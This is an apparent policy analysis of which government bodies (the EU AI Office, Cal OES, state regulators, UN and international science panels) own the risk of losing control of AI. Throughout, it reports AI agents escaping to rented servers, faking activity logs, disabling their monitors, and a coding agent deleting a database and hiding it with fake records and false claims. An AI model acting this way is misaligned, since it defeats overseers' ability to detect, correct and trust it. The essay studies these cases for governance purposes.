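Article 2(3) also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The usual justification is that the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. A developer keeps its duties for a model on general sale even if an army also buys it. But the AI Office would have no say if an army's own AI agent malfunctioned, and whether anyone else was responsible would depend on the country.

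Article 55 binds companies even if they don't sign the Code, but those that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. Meta has not signed it. Elon Musk's X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one that covers loss of control.

Unlike Meta, a signatory has specifically promised to assess loss of control. In a case against Meta, the Commission would have to show that loss of control is a systemic risk under the Act's general definition, with only a recital to support it. The Commission already includes loss of control in its own list of systemic risks, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports. The recital's wording is close enough to the list's for a court to agree with the Commission.

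### Who checks the companies' work

The developer in the example tested its own model against its own limits and wrote its own safety report. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, objected to this. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

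The Commission responds that companies must also use outside experts for their most capable models, and that it is developing its own testing capacity. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Officials can interview a company's staff during an investigation.

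The Office employs about 125 people, and the Commission announced 38 more as enforcement began. Some of the staff work on copyright, labels for AI-generated images and help for companies that want to adopt AI, rather than on advanced models. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks.

Touzet suggested concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models. This would help, because a dozen specialists could follow four or five companies fairly closely. But they would still have trouble understanding what they found, since METR and Redwood's investigators needed AI agents to read the transcripts of a single incident.

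### How much of the risk the Office owns

Unlike American attorneys general, the Office and its panel assess the risk of loss of control across the industry. In November the Office briefed its advisory forum on recent incidents and on the automation of AI research. The Office also has binding rules to enforce, although companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept. It has the legal means to monitor released models but still learns of some incidents from newspapers.

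The Office's accountability is less clear. It is not an independent agency, and the Commission decides on fines and withdrawals. Virkkunen has to answer questions in the European Parliament, but the Parliament can dismiss only the whole Commission, which it is unlikely to do over one AI incident. The Commission also wants Europe to catch up in AI, so it has some of the same conflict of interest as the US Commerce Department. Benifei wants the Office to have political backing and operational independence, which suggests he isn't confident it has them now.

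So the second premise of the orphan argument is false in the European Union, at least for models on the market. Lawmakers assigned the risk to the AI Office, which is asking companies about it. The premise remains plausible for models still in training or in internal use, because the Office's authority over them is disputed.

Responding to an emergency would be harder than supervising developers. Under a rule of EU product law that Article 94 incorporates, the Commission must normally give a developer at least 10 working days to comment before taking a measure against it. The Commission can skip this wait in urgent cases, so it could in principle issue an order within hours. But the order would go to the developer, which may already want to stop the agent and be unable to.

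Of the four rented servers in Virginia, London, Helsinki and Mumbai, only the one in Helsinki is in the EU, and the Office has no authority over the company that hosts it. Withdrawing the model from the market would only stop its sale, so removing the copy in Helsinki would still be a job for the Finnish authorities. Under the Code, the developer could take five days to tell the Office that the agent had escaped, and by then that copy might have made others.

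## Emergency managers and the offices that receive incident reports

If copies of a runaway AI agent knocked out hospitals or power supplies, somebody would have to remove the copies, and somebody would also have to find generators, move patients and tell the public what to do. Emergency managers do the second job after floods and earthquakes. In the United States they work for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and for state bodies such as the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

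Emergency managers plan mainly for consequences. A hospital without electricity needs fuel within hours, whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent cut the supply. The officials who send the fuel don't need to know whether the agent was misaligned or merely broken, whereas a prosecutor has to show that someone had a guilty mind.

In the 1990s, American counter-terrorism policy made the FBI responsible for dealing with the terrorists and FEMA for dealing with the damage. If governments divided the work on AI this way, emergency managers would handle the damage and somebody else would still have to stop the agent. The damage would also be harder to handle separately than flood damage, because the agent might still be active. If it had entered the hospital's systems through a remote maintenance connection, engineers who restored the connection to get the generators running could let it back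 in.

### What RAND found missing

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined how ready governments and companies were for an AI system that escapes human oversight. The research organisation RAND published it a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

They found problems at each stage of a response. Experts disagreed about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs to look for. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and people could modify openly available models without being monitored. There was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks differed on escalation. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls might not be enough to contain a system, especially if it had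 gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

OpenAI's failure to act on what one of its teams saw in May fits the finding on escalation closely.

Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that work fast. They say governments should agree with developers on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources better, consider making incident reports compulsory, and set up protected channels for employees to raise an alarm. They also want AI safety institutes to work with developers and outside researchers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

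The study gives most of the public tasks to "governments" or "relevant government departments", so a minister who accepted every recommendation might still not know which department should handle each one.

### Borrowing a method from intelligence

Emergency managers can evacuate a coast before a hurricane arrives because meteorologists tell them its path and strength. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes providing similar advance notice for AI with a method from military intelligence called indications and warning. American analysts developed it early in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack.

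An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. For example, analysts might choose the cancellation of soldiers' leave as an indicator of a coming invasion. An intercepted order cancelling leave would then be an indication.

The institute drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, as well as interviews and two crisis exercises. It chose seven indicators of a coming loss of control:

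- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulating vulnerable people
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorization
- learning the wrong goal in training
- gradually losing alignment after release

To identify deception, analysts would look for a system that systematically creates false beliefs in people. Its answers might differ between tests and real use, or between types of user. The institute cites as one indication a coding agent that deleted a company's database in 2025, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide what it had done. The agent also wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data, which delayed the recovery.

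An official would then have to decide which of the institute's warning levels the evidence supports. An isolated incident in real use belongs at level 2, "medium". But the institute also treats the case as evidence of scheming and self-preservation, and its description of level 4, "severe", includes strategic concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in a single case. That description also includes widespread incidents, whereas this case involved one deleted database. The institute doesn't make clear how many of the conditions must hold, so two careful officials could reach different levels from the same facts.

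The institute takes no position on which level the world has reached. It also doesn't name a responsible official or require any action at any level, so someone would have to add both before an emergency manager could use the scale to trigger a response.

The institute acknowledges that control might fail in ways nobody has thought of, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that these systems act faster than people can respond. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missiles without their owner's permission, but most of the evidence about an AI system is in its developer's logs, so an official using the method would depend on developers to report what they found.

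### Who receives reports in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require incident reports. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of frontier models must tell Cal OES about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police, so Cal OES might not hear of the most urgent cases first.

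A report can be very short, since it only has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The Act gives Cal OES no power to demand further documents, inspect a laboratory or stop a model. Only the state attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

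Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. These may be more useful for spotting misalignment. However, the Act tells Cal OES to limit access to staff who need the information, and the clause that lets it pass reports to other bodies doesn't mention the summaries.

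In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise restrictions of this kind in state laws. They argue that the federal government will often have to deal with a serious loss of control, so information about it is much less useful if it stays in a state agency with limited authority.

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier text of the act under which developers would have reported to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, instead creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

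The New York office will have more authority than Cal OES. It can write rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the law firm Davis Polk reports that it can enforce some provisions against large developers. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that those developers will also pay towards the department's costs. As a financial regulator, the department has useful experience supervising reluctant companies, but less experience keeping hospitals running.

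Illinois requires developers to report incidents to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, as well as to the attorney general. The agency will also get regular summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Unlike California, Illinois requires annual outside audits of large developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the agency will receive redacted copies. The agency's staff already license users of radioactive materials, so they have some experience of preventing accidents as well as responding to them.

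| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to any appropriate authority | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reporting begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
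| What the receiving office may do | Review reports and pass them on; accept an equivalent federal rule | Write rules and enforce some provisions | Issue guidance and receive audits |
| First public summary | From January 2027 | 2028 | January 2029 |

The Illinois deadlines and starting date come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The date of the first Illinois summary comes from Carahsoft, a technology supplier. New York's 24-hour rule and the date of its first summary come from the wiki article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

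New York and Illinois ask for reports sooner than the five days that Europe's code allows for a serious security breach. Even a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI discovered its problem on July 19 and told the public on July 21, a day before a report would have been due.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Arnold and Llerena point out that all three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require that somebody has already been harmed. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is a catastrophe that has already happened, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. An agent that copied itself to servers in four countries and hurt nobody would not qualify under any of these three, even if it were very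 hard to stop.

A model's deception of its developer need not cause injury, but it must meet the same conditions as in the FRONTIER Act, including a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack might meet some of these conditions but was least likely to meet the one about catastrophe. They object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until they have the information a report is supposed to provide.

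Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said at a California Assembly committee hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Investigators from METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days later, including that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes deception easier to show, but it does not establish whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

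New York's abandoned text might have covered the attack more easily because it included events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request.

No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical incident report with Cal OES. Some may have filed without the public knowing, because the reports cannot be obtained through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies lawmakers see may leave out what companies call trade secrets. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The first annual summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated, so it may reveal little more than the number of reports.

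OpenAI had opposed the California law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover serious incidents during training and evaluation. Cal OES would then hear about more cases before anybody got hurt, but it would still have to work out what they meant.

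### A report with no emergency in it

Suppose a developer tells Cal OES that agents in its research division have been switching off the software that monitors them. Nobody is injured and no service has failed, so there is no evacuation or repair to organize. Cal OES would instead need to find out why the agents do this and whether the next model will do it more. That would require outside specialists, and only the developer could change the training.

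Cal OES hosts its reporting portal on the web page of its cybersecurity centre, whose staff probably know more about security breaches than about how a model acquires its goals. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's early implementation choices, including how it triages incident information, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES, so the agency is acquiring some expertise.

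### Whether planners would press for prevention

Supporters of emergency managers could reply that people who have to plan for a disaster soon want others to prevent it. An official writing a plan for a runaway agent would need to know which data centres the state could disconnect, who could authorize it, and how long hospitals could manage without them. If the answers were bad, she would have a reason to complain to the governor before an incident. Exercises can have a similar effect. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that its two exercises exposed a gap in understanding of what a loss of control could involve.

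This has happened with nuclear power. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, concluded that it could not safely evacuate residents after an accident at the new Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The dispute delayed the plant's licence for years, and the plant closed in 1989 without operating commercially.

Suffolk County had influence because federal rules tied a nuclear licence to emergency planning. No similar rule gives Cal OES influence over AI developers. Large developers must publish how they would respond to a critical safety incident, but Cal OES doesn't approve their plans, and a poor plan does not delay a model's release.

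Cal OES does not appear to have pressed for more either. After the attack, its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is weak evidence against the argument, because the Act requires Cal OES to collect reports, not to plan for a runaway agent. Lawmakers could easily add a planning duty. To give Cal OES the influence that Suffolk County had, they would also have to let a bad plan delay a model's release, and Cal OES would then need staff who could judge the plans.

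## International scientific bodies as assessors of the risk

An office that receives a report about misbehaving AI agents has to judge how serious the problem is, but few offices have staff who can do this. Scientists from many countries could instead assess the risk together and share their conclusions with every government.

Assessing a risk means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, while managing it means deciding what to do about it. A scientist might estimate that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping from its developer each year, but she can't tell from that number alone whether the government should allow the model. In 1983 the US National Research Council advised regulators to keep the two activities distinct. It also advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. This would be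 even harder for an international assessor of misalignment, because many countries may have no regulator for it to talk to.

### Who runs the assessments

Three international groups already do some of this work.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Network of national AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members | Each government staffs its own institute |
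| Who supports it | Britain's AISI and Mila, a Quebec research institute, supply the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Each government funds its own institute |
| What it covers | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Ways to measure and test advanced AI |
| Do governments approve the text? | No | No | The members are themselves public bodies |

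More than 30 researchers write the safety report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Government nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and colleagues have full discretion over the text. Nine of the secretariat's 14 members work for AISI, so Britain probably pays much of the cost. For the 2026 edition, the writers dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly because the UN panel would cover broader concerns.

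Governments set up that panel through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution that passed without a vote. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Inquirer reports that the UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They may not examine military AI, which the EU's AI Act also excludes, so the risk of an army losing control of an AI agent would be outside their remit.

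The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The UK government announced that, after a meeting in San Diego, the members had removed "Safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator. The network has ten members.

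### What they have concluded about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues think a severe loss of control would require an AI system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. Agents still failed at long tasks, and models could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves.

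They also report that experts disagree about how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The attack on Hugging Face counts against the argument about monitoring, because OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the agents in time. But it does not refute the February judgement, which concerned much more severe cases.

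Some of the evidence was already old when Bengio and colleagues published their report. Their chart of skills relevant to replication covers GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in May 2024 and February 2025. It leaves out stronger models for which AISI had already published results, even though AISI staff helped run the report's secretariat. Palisade Research's self-replication experiment came after the report, later in 2026.

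The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, 2026, twelve days before Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents. The panel found that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. It thought existing oversight could not adequately manage systems that hide their abilities or intentions.

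The panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement, but its main passage on loss of control does not mention the split that Bengio and colleagues describe. The panel names jobs, biological weapons and the environment among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, but not loss of control. The members claim only "broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every point. Some members may therefore doubt the warnings about loss of control, but a minister could not tell from the text how many do.

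A warning that appears in both reports should not count as two independent opinions. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the safety report and members of the panel. The panel also cites the safety report repeatedly.

The national institutes are better placed to examine models directly, because AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, already test some of them for developers. But their network concentrates on how to test. Its members published a document on best practice in 2026, according to AISI, but the network does not appear to have published a joint judgement of how serious the risk is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking early abilities such as replication and resistance to shutdown, and studying how often and why systems use them, which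 the institutes could do together.

### Climate reports and nuclear inspections

The UN panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily. The IPCC produces a major report in roughly four steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists makes the selection.
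2. The authors assess published research without doing new research for the report. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works.
3. Outside experts and governments comment on drafts, and the authors respond. That volume drew about 78,000 comments.
4. Governments approve a summary line by line, while the authors check that each change remains consistent with the science.

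Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the conclusions later. It also lets governments remove material they dislike. In 2014 they removed charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, although the information remained in the longer report.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can go and look for evidence. Its inspections work like this:

1. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons agrees to declare its nuclear material to the agency.
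2. Inspectors visit the sites, measure the material, take samples and install seals and cameras.
3. The agency compares what they find with what the country declared.
4. If the country has broken its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The agency asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. The inspectors had assessed the danger well, but the governments that received their findings failed to stop North Korea, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

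#### When companies hold the evidence

The IPCC's method relies on public evidence, but the UN panel notes that government experts mostly receive the AI test data that developers choose to share. If the panel had tried to assess the Hugging Face attack from published work, it would have had little evidence until August 26, when OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood reported. Even then, OpenAI had set the terms of the outside investigation.

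An AI assessor would therefore need something like the IAEA's right of entry. The IAEA's Additional Protocol lets a country protect commercially sensitive information during a visit, as long as the inspectors can still answer their questions. AI inspectors could similarly read logs and run tests on a developer's own machines without taking copies of the model.

Knowing what to measure would be harder. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and inspectors can weigh plutonium. Nobody has a comparable quantity for misalignment. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre to see who was able to train a large model, but they could not learn the model's goals that way.

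#### When the evidence changes within months

The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Suppose the evidence in an annual report is six months old when it comes out, and an official consults the report a year later. The evidence is then 18 months old, and over that time the length of task has grown by a factor of between

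2^(18/7) ≈ 6 and 2^(18/4) ≈ 23.

Longer tasks don't necessarily mean worse misalignment, but the official would be reading about much weaker systems than the ones in use.

Short updates would help, like the two that Bengio's team published between its 2025 and 2026 editions. The UN panel can issue briefs at any time, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The subjects it proposes for briefs include child safety and the environment but not loss of control, although the list is open. Copying line-by-line approval for such updates would be a mistake, because a government that wanted to delay a warning could argue about its wording.

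Other parts of the IPCC's method would transfer more easily. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, and it gives words about probability fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood". That may be accurate, but an official can't use it to compare AI with a flood or a pandemic. Reporting how many experts favoured each range of probabilities would give the official at least some basis for comparison.

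The most useful assessor would probably combine open review like the IPCC's with inspectors who could enter laboratories. National institutes could supply the inspectors, but their governments would have to give them a legal right of access. A joint inspection body that depended on invitations would have the same weakness as METR's investigation.

### Help for national agencies, or an excuse

Shared assessments would be most useful to governments that can't make their own. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a loss of control would also make it easier for the Finnish and Indian response teams to act together if copies of one agent were running in Helsinki and Mumbai.

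A large panel can also make it easier to give a warning. A scientist who fears looking alarmist, as the participants in Caviola and colleagues' studies did, may be more willing to speak as one of 40 people from 37 countries.

The danger is that governments support the report and do nothing more. In his foreword to the 2026 safety report, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called it an "essential tool" for policymakers. He also answered a parliamentary question about preparedness for loss of control by pointing to AISI's research. That written answer is consistent with a government treating assessment as a substitute for responsibility, though one answer proves little about British policy.

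The UN panel's role is "scientific rather than regulatory", according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, and its members may not prescribe policy. Bengio's team makes no specific policy recommendations either, so neither group can tell a government which ministry should be responsible for the risk. At the launch of the UN panel's findings, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026), but he has no power to make them act.

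Climate change offers evidence for both sides. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common basis for the climate treaty they signed in 1992. Since then, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60%. The rise shows that governments can accept an assessment for decades without doing enough in response. It doesn't show that the IPCC gave them an excuse, because nobody knows how much higher emissions would be without the reports.

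One modest remedy would be for governments to agree to respond to each UN assessment and name the official responsible for the risk of loss of control. A government without such an official would have to say so publicly. The United States has a similar rule for transport safety, under which the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. The arrangement would cost very little and would not require the UN panel to recommend anything. However, a minister could name someone with no powers or staff. The EU's scientific panel has a more direct route, because it can alert an office that can investigate a developer.

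### American and Chinese participation

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an assessment without both countries would miss much of the evidence. Each country currently takes part in only some of the work.

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). China voted in favour. The Inquirer quoted the American delegate as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." She feared the influence of authoritarian governments and objected to how the UN had selected the members. The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts.

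China also nominated an adviser to the safety report, but the United States is not on the report's list of nominating governments. The industry reviewers, by contrast, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no Chinese developer. The United States belongs to the network of institutes, but China does not.

The United States and China also agreed to hold direct talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI".

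In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could become a limited form of joint assessment, but neither side has offered to let the other inspect its laboratories.

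Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

The governments would also have to agree on when to send a warning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company's servers and copied some files, Triolo's trigger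 would require a warning, but Chan's might not. A low threshold would give the other side more time to look for copies of the agent, but each government would have to admit more often that its companies had lost control of something.

Triolo said that before the US and Chinese governments could warn each other about serious AI incidents, both would need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report them. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, although the FRONTIER Act would create one. The US official responsible for warning China might therefore not know about the break-in until Chinese officials report it.

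## How earlier risks without an owner acquired one

Government bodies now manage some risks that none managed before. In the United States, NASA took on asteroid impacts, a council of regulators took on threats to the whole financial system, and a large new department took on homeland security. Britain gave responsibility for threats to its financial system to a committee at its central bank, which allows a comparison between two designs for the same job.

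### Looking for asteroids

The first major search for asteroids that come near Earth began only in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*. In 1992 a study for NASA, *The Spaceguard Survey*, estimated that about 2,000 objects over a kilometre wide crossed Earth's orbit and that astronomers knew of fewer than 10% of them. An impact by one of these could cause a global catastrophe, but on average such impacts happen less than once in 100,000 years. The study called for six telescopes at a cost of about $50 million. The network was never built, according to *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* by Landis, Johnson and Fast.

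In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. The House science committee took up the danger to Earth while the fragments were still landing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cosmic Collision Has Earthlings Looking Skyward* (1994). The next month NASA announced that one of the comet's discoverers would lead work on a ten-year plan to find threatening objects over a kilometre wide. People neglect catastrophes they have never seen, but seeing one on another planet was apparently enough to interest Congress.

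In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of kilometre-sized near-Earth objects within ten years. NASA had no money for new telescopes, so it mostly refurbished old ones, and it reached the target at the end of 2010. A 2005 law set a harder target of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed that target, and by April 2025 it had found about 45% of them, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

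*NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds* reports that the search's budget was still only about $4 million in 2009 and reached $40 million in 2014. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people, explains at most part of this increase. Much of the increase came before the explosion, and the budget doubled between 2013 and 2014 as part of a plan that also involved finding small asteroids for a spacecraft to visit.

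In September 2014 NASA's auditors criticised the agency for leaving one official to run a loosely organised programme. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, and officials used the audit to justify it. The B612 Foundation, a campaign group, also credited the audit in *Our response to the NASA Planetary Defense Office* (2016). NASA's published history places more emphasis on growing concern about impacts. Both explanations could be right, since an audit is easier to act on when people already care about the subject.

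#### What the office achieved

NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office finds and tracks dangerous objects, issues warnings and leads the government's planning for an impact. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success.

NASA must also notify the White House, Congress and other agencies if an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. An asteroid called 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025 and NASA sent the warnings. A month later, new observations had reduced the chance to almost zero. Because the rule was clear, nobody had to argue about whether the case was serious enough to report, whereas AI developers and state officials must argue about that under California's law.

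The office is still weak in other ways. In May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, plus a contractor and part-time staff. It belongs to a science division whose leaders care more about exploring planets, so it competes for money with missions to Mars. Its agreements with the Energy Department, the Space Force and the National Science Foundation are not binding. NASA's plan also assigns some of the work to other offices in the agency, and some of them did not know they had been assigned it.

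The next big step is a space telescope called NEO Surveyor. NASA expected to need $174 million for it in 2023 but provided $90 million. Funding shortages helped raise its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. NASA was still developing it in October (NASA 2026). The telescope should take 10 to 12 years of operation to reach the 90% target, which means about 2040, twenty years late. Without it, the wait would probably be longer. NASA had found 24% of the objects by September 2014 and has since added about two percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 90% in about 2048.

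Even that schedule depends on yearly budgets. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget, which includes planetary defence, by 46%. The proposal would also end a mission to study the asteroid Apophis when it passes close to Earth in 2029. Congress had restored part of the mission's funding after a similar proposal the year before, according to *Trump's NASA cuts would leave U of A asteroid mission dead*.

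NASA made considerable progress but never got enough money to finish the job on time. The target helped because it made the failure obvious. After NASA missed the 2020 deadline, Congress told it to prioritize NEO Surveyor and to report every year until it reached the 90% target.

The comparison between asteroids and misalignment fails mainly because companies build AI, while asteroids occur naturally. NASA could start looking for asteroids without costing any company money or needing the power to inspect anyone. An AI regulator would have to get information from companies that might prefer to keep it private, and would sometimes have to stop them from doing something profitable.

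### Banks that looked safe one at a time

Financial risk is closer to AI risk in this respect, because banks create much of it themselves and profit from taking it. Many officials supervised banks before 2008, but supervisors traditionally checked the soundness of individual firms, which *The Macroprudential Turn* (Hockett, 2015) distinguishes from features of the financial system that can endanger all of it.

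Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, funded by $5 billion of its own capital and $95 billion of debt, and wants to keep its assets at 20 times its capital. If the assets lose 1% of their value, it has $99 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital, so it sells $19 billion of assets to get back to 20. Its supervisor would approve, since the bank is reducing its risk. But if many other banks hold the same assets and sell too, prices fall again. A further 2% fall costs the bank $1.6 billion of its remaining $80 billion, leaving it with $2.4 billion of capital, less than half of what it started with. It then has to sell about another $30 billion of assets.

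Every bank in this example has acted prudently, and every supervisor has done its job properly. Somebody would have had to look at all the banks together to see the problem.

Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, argued in a 2014 speech that no one had both a clear duty to guard against risks to the financial system as a whole and the authority to act. The speech, *Institutions for Macroprudential Regulation* (Brookings), describes the Federal Reserve as the closest to an owner, but its responsibility for the whole system was more implied than stated, and its powers mostly covered banks. The Bank of England published reports on risks to financial stability, but *The Interactions of Macroprudential and Monetary Policies* (Kohn 2013) points out that neither the Bank nor the regulators had clear authority over tools to deal with them. Britain's AI Security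 Institute is in a similar position on the risk of losing control of AI.

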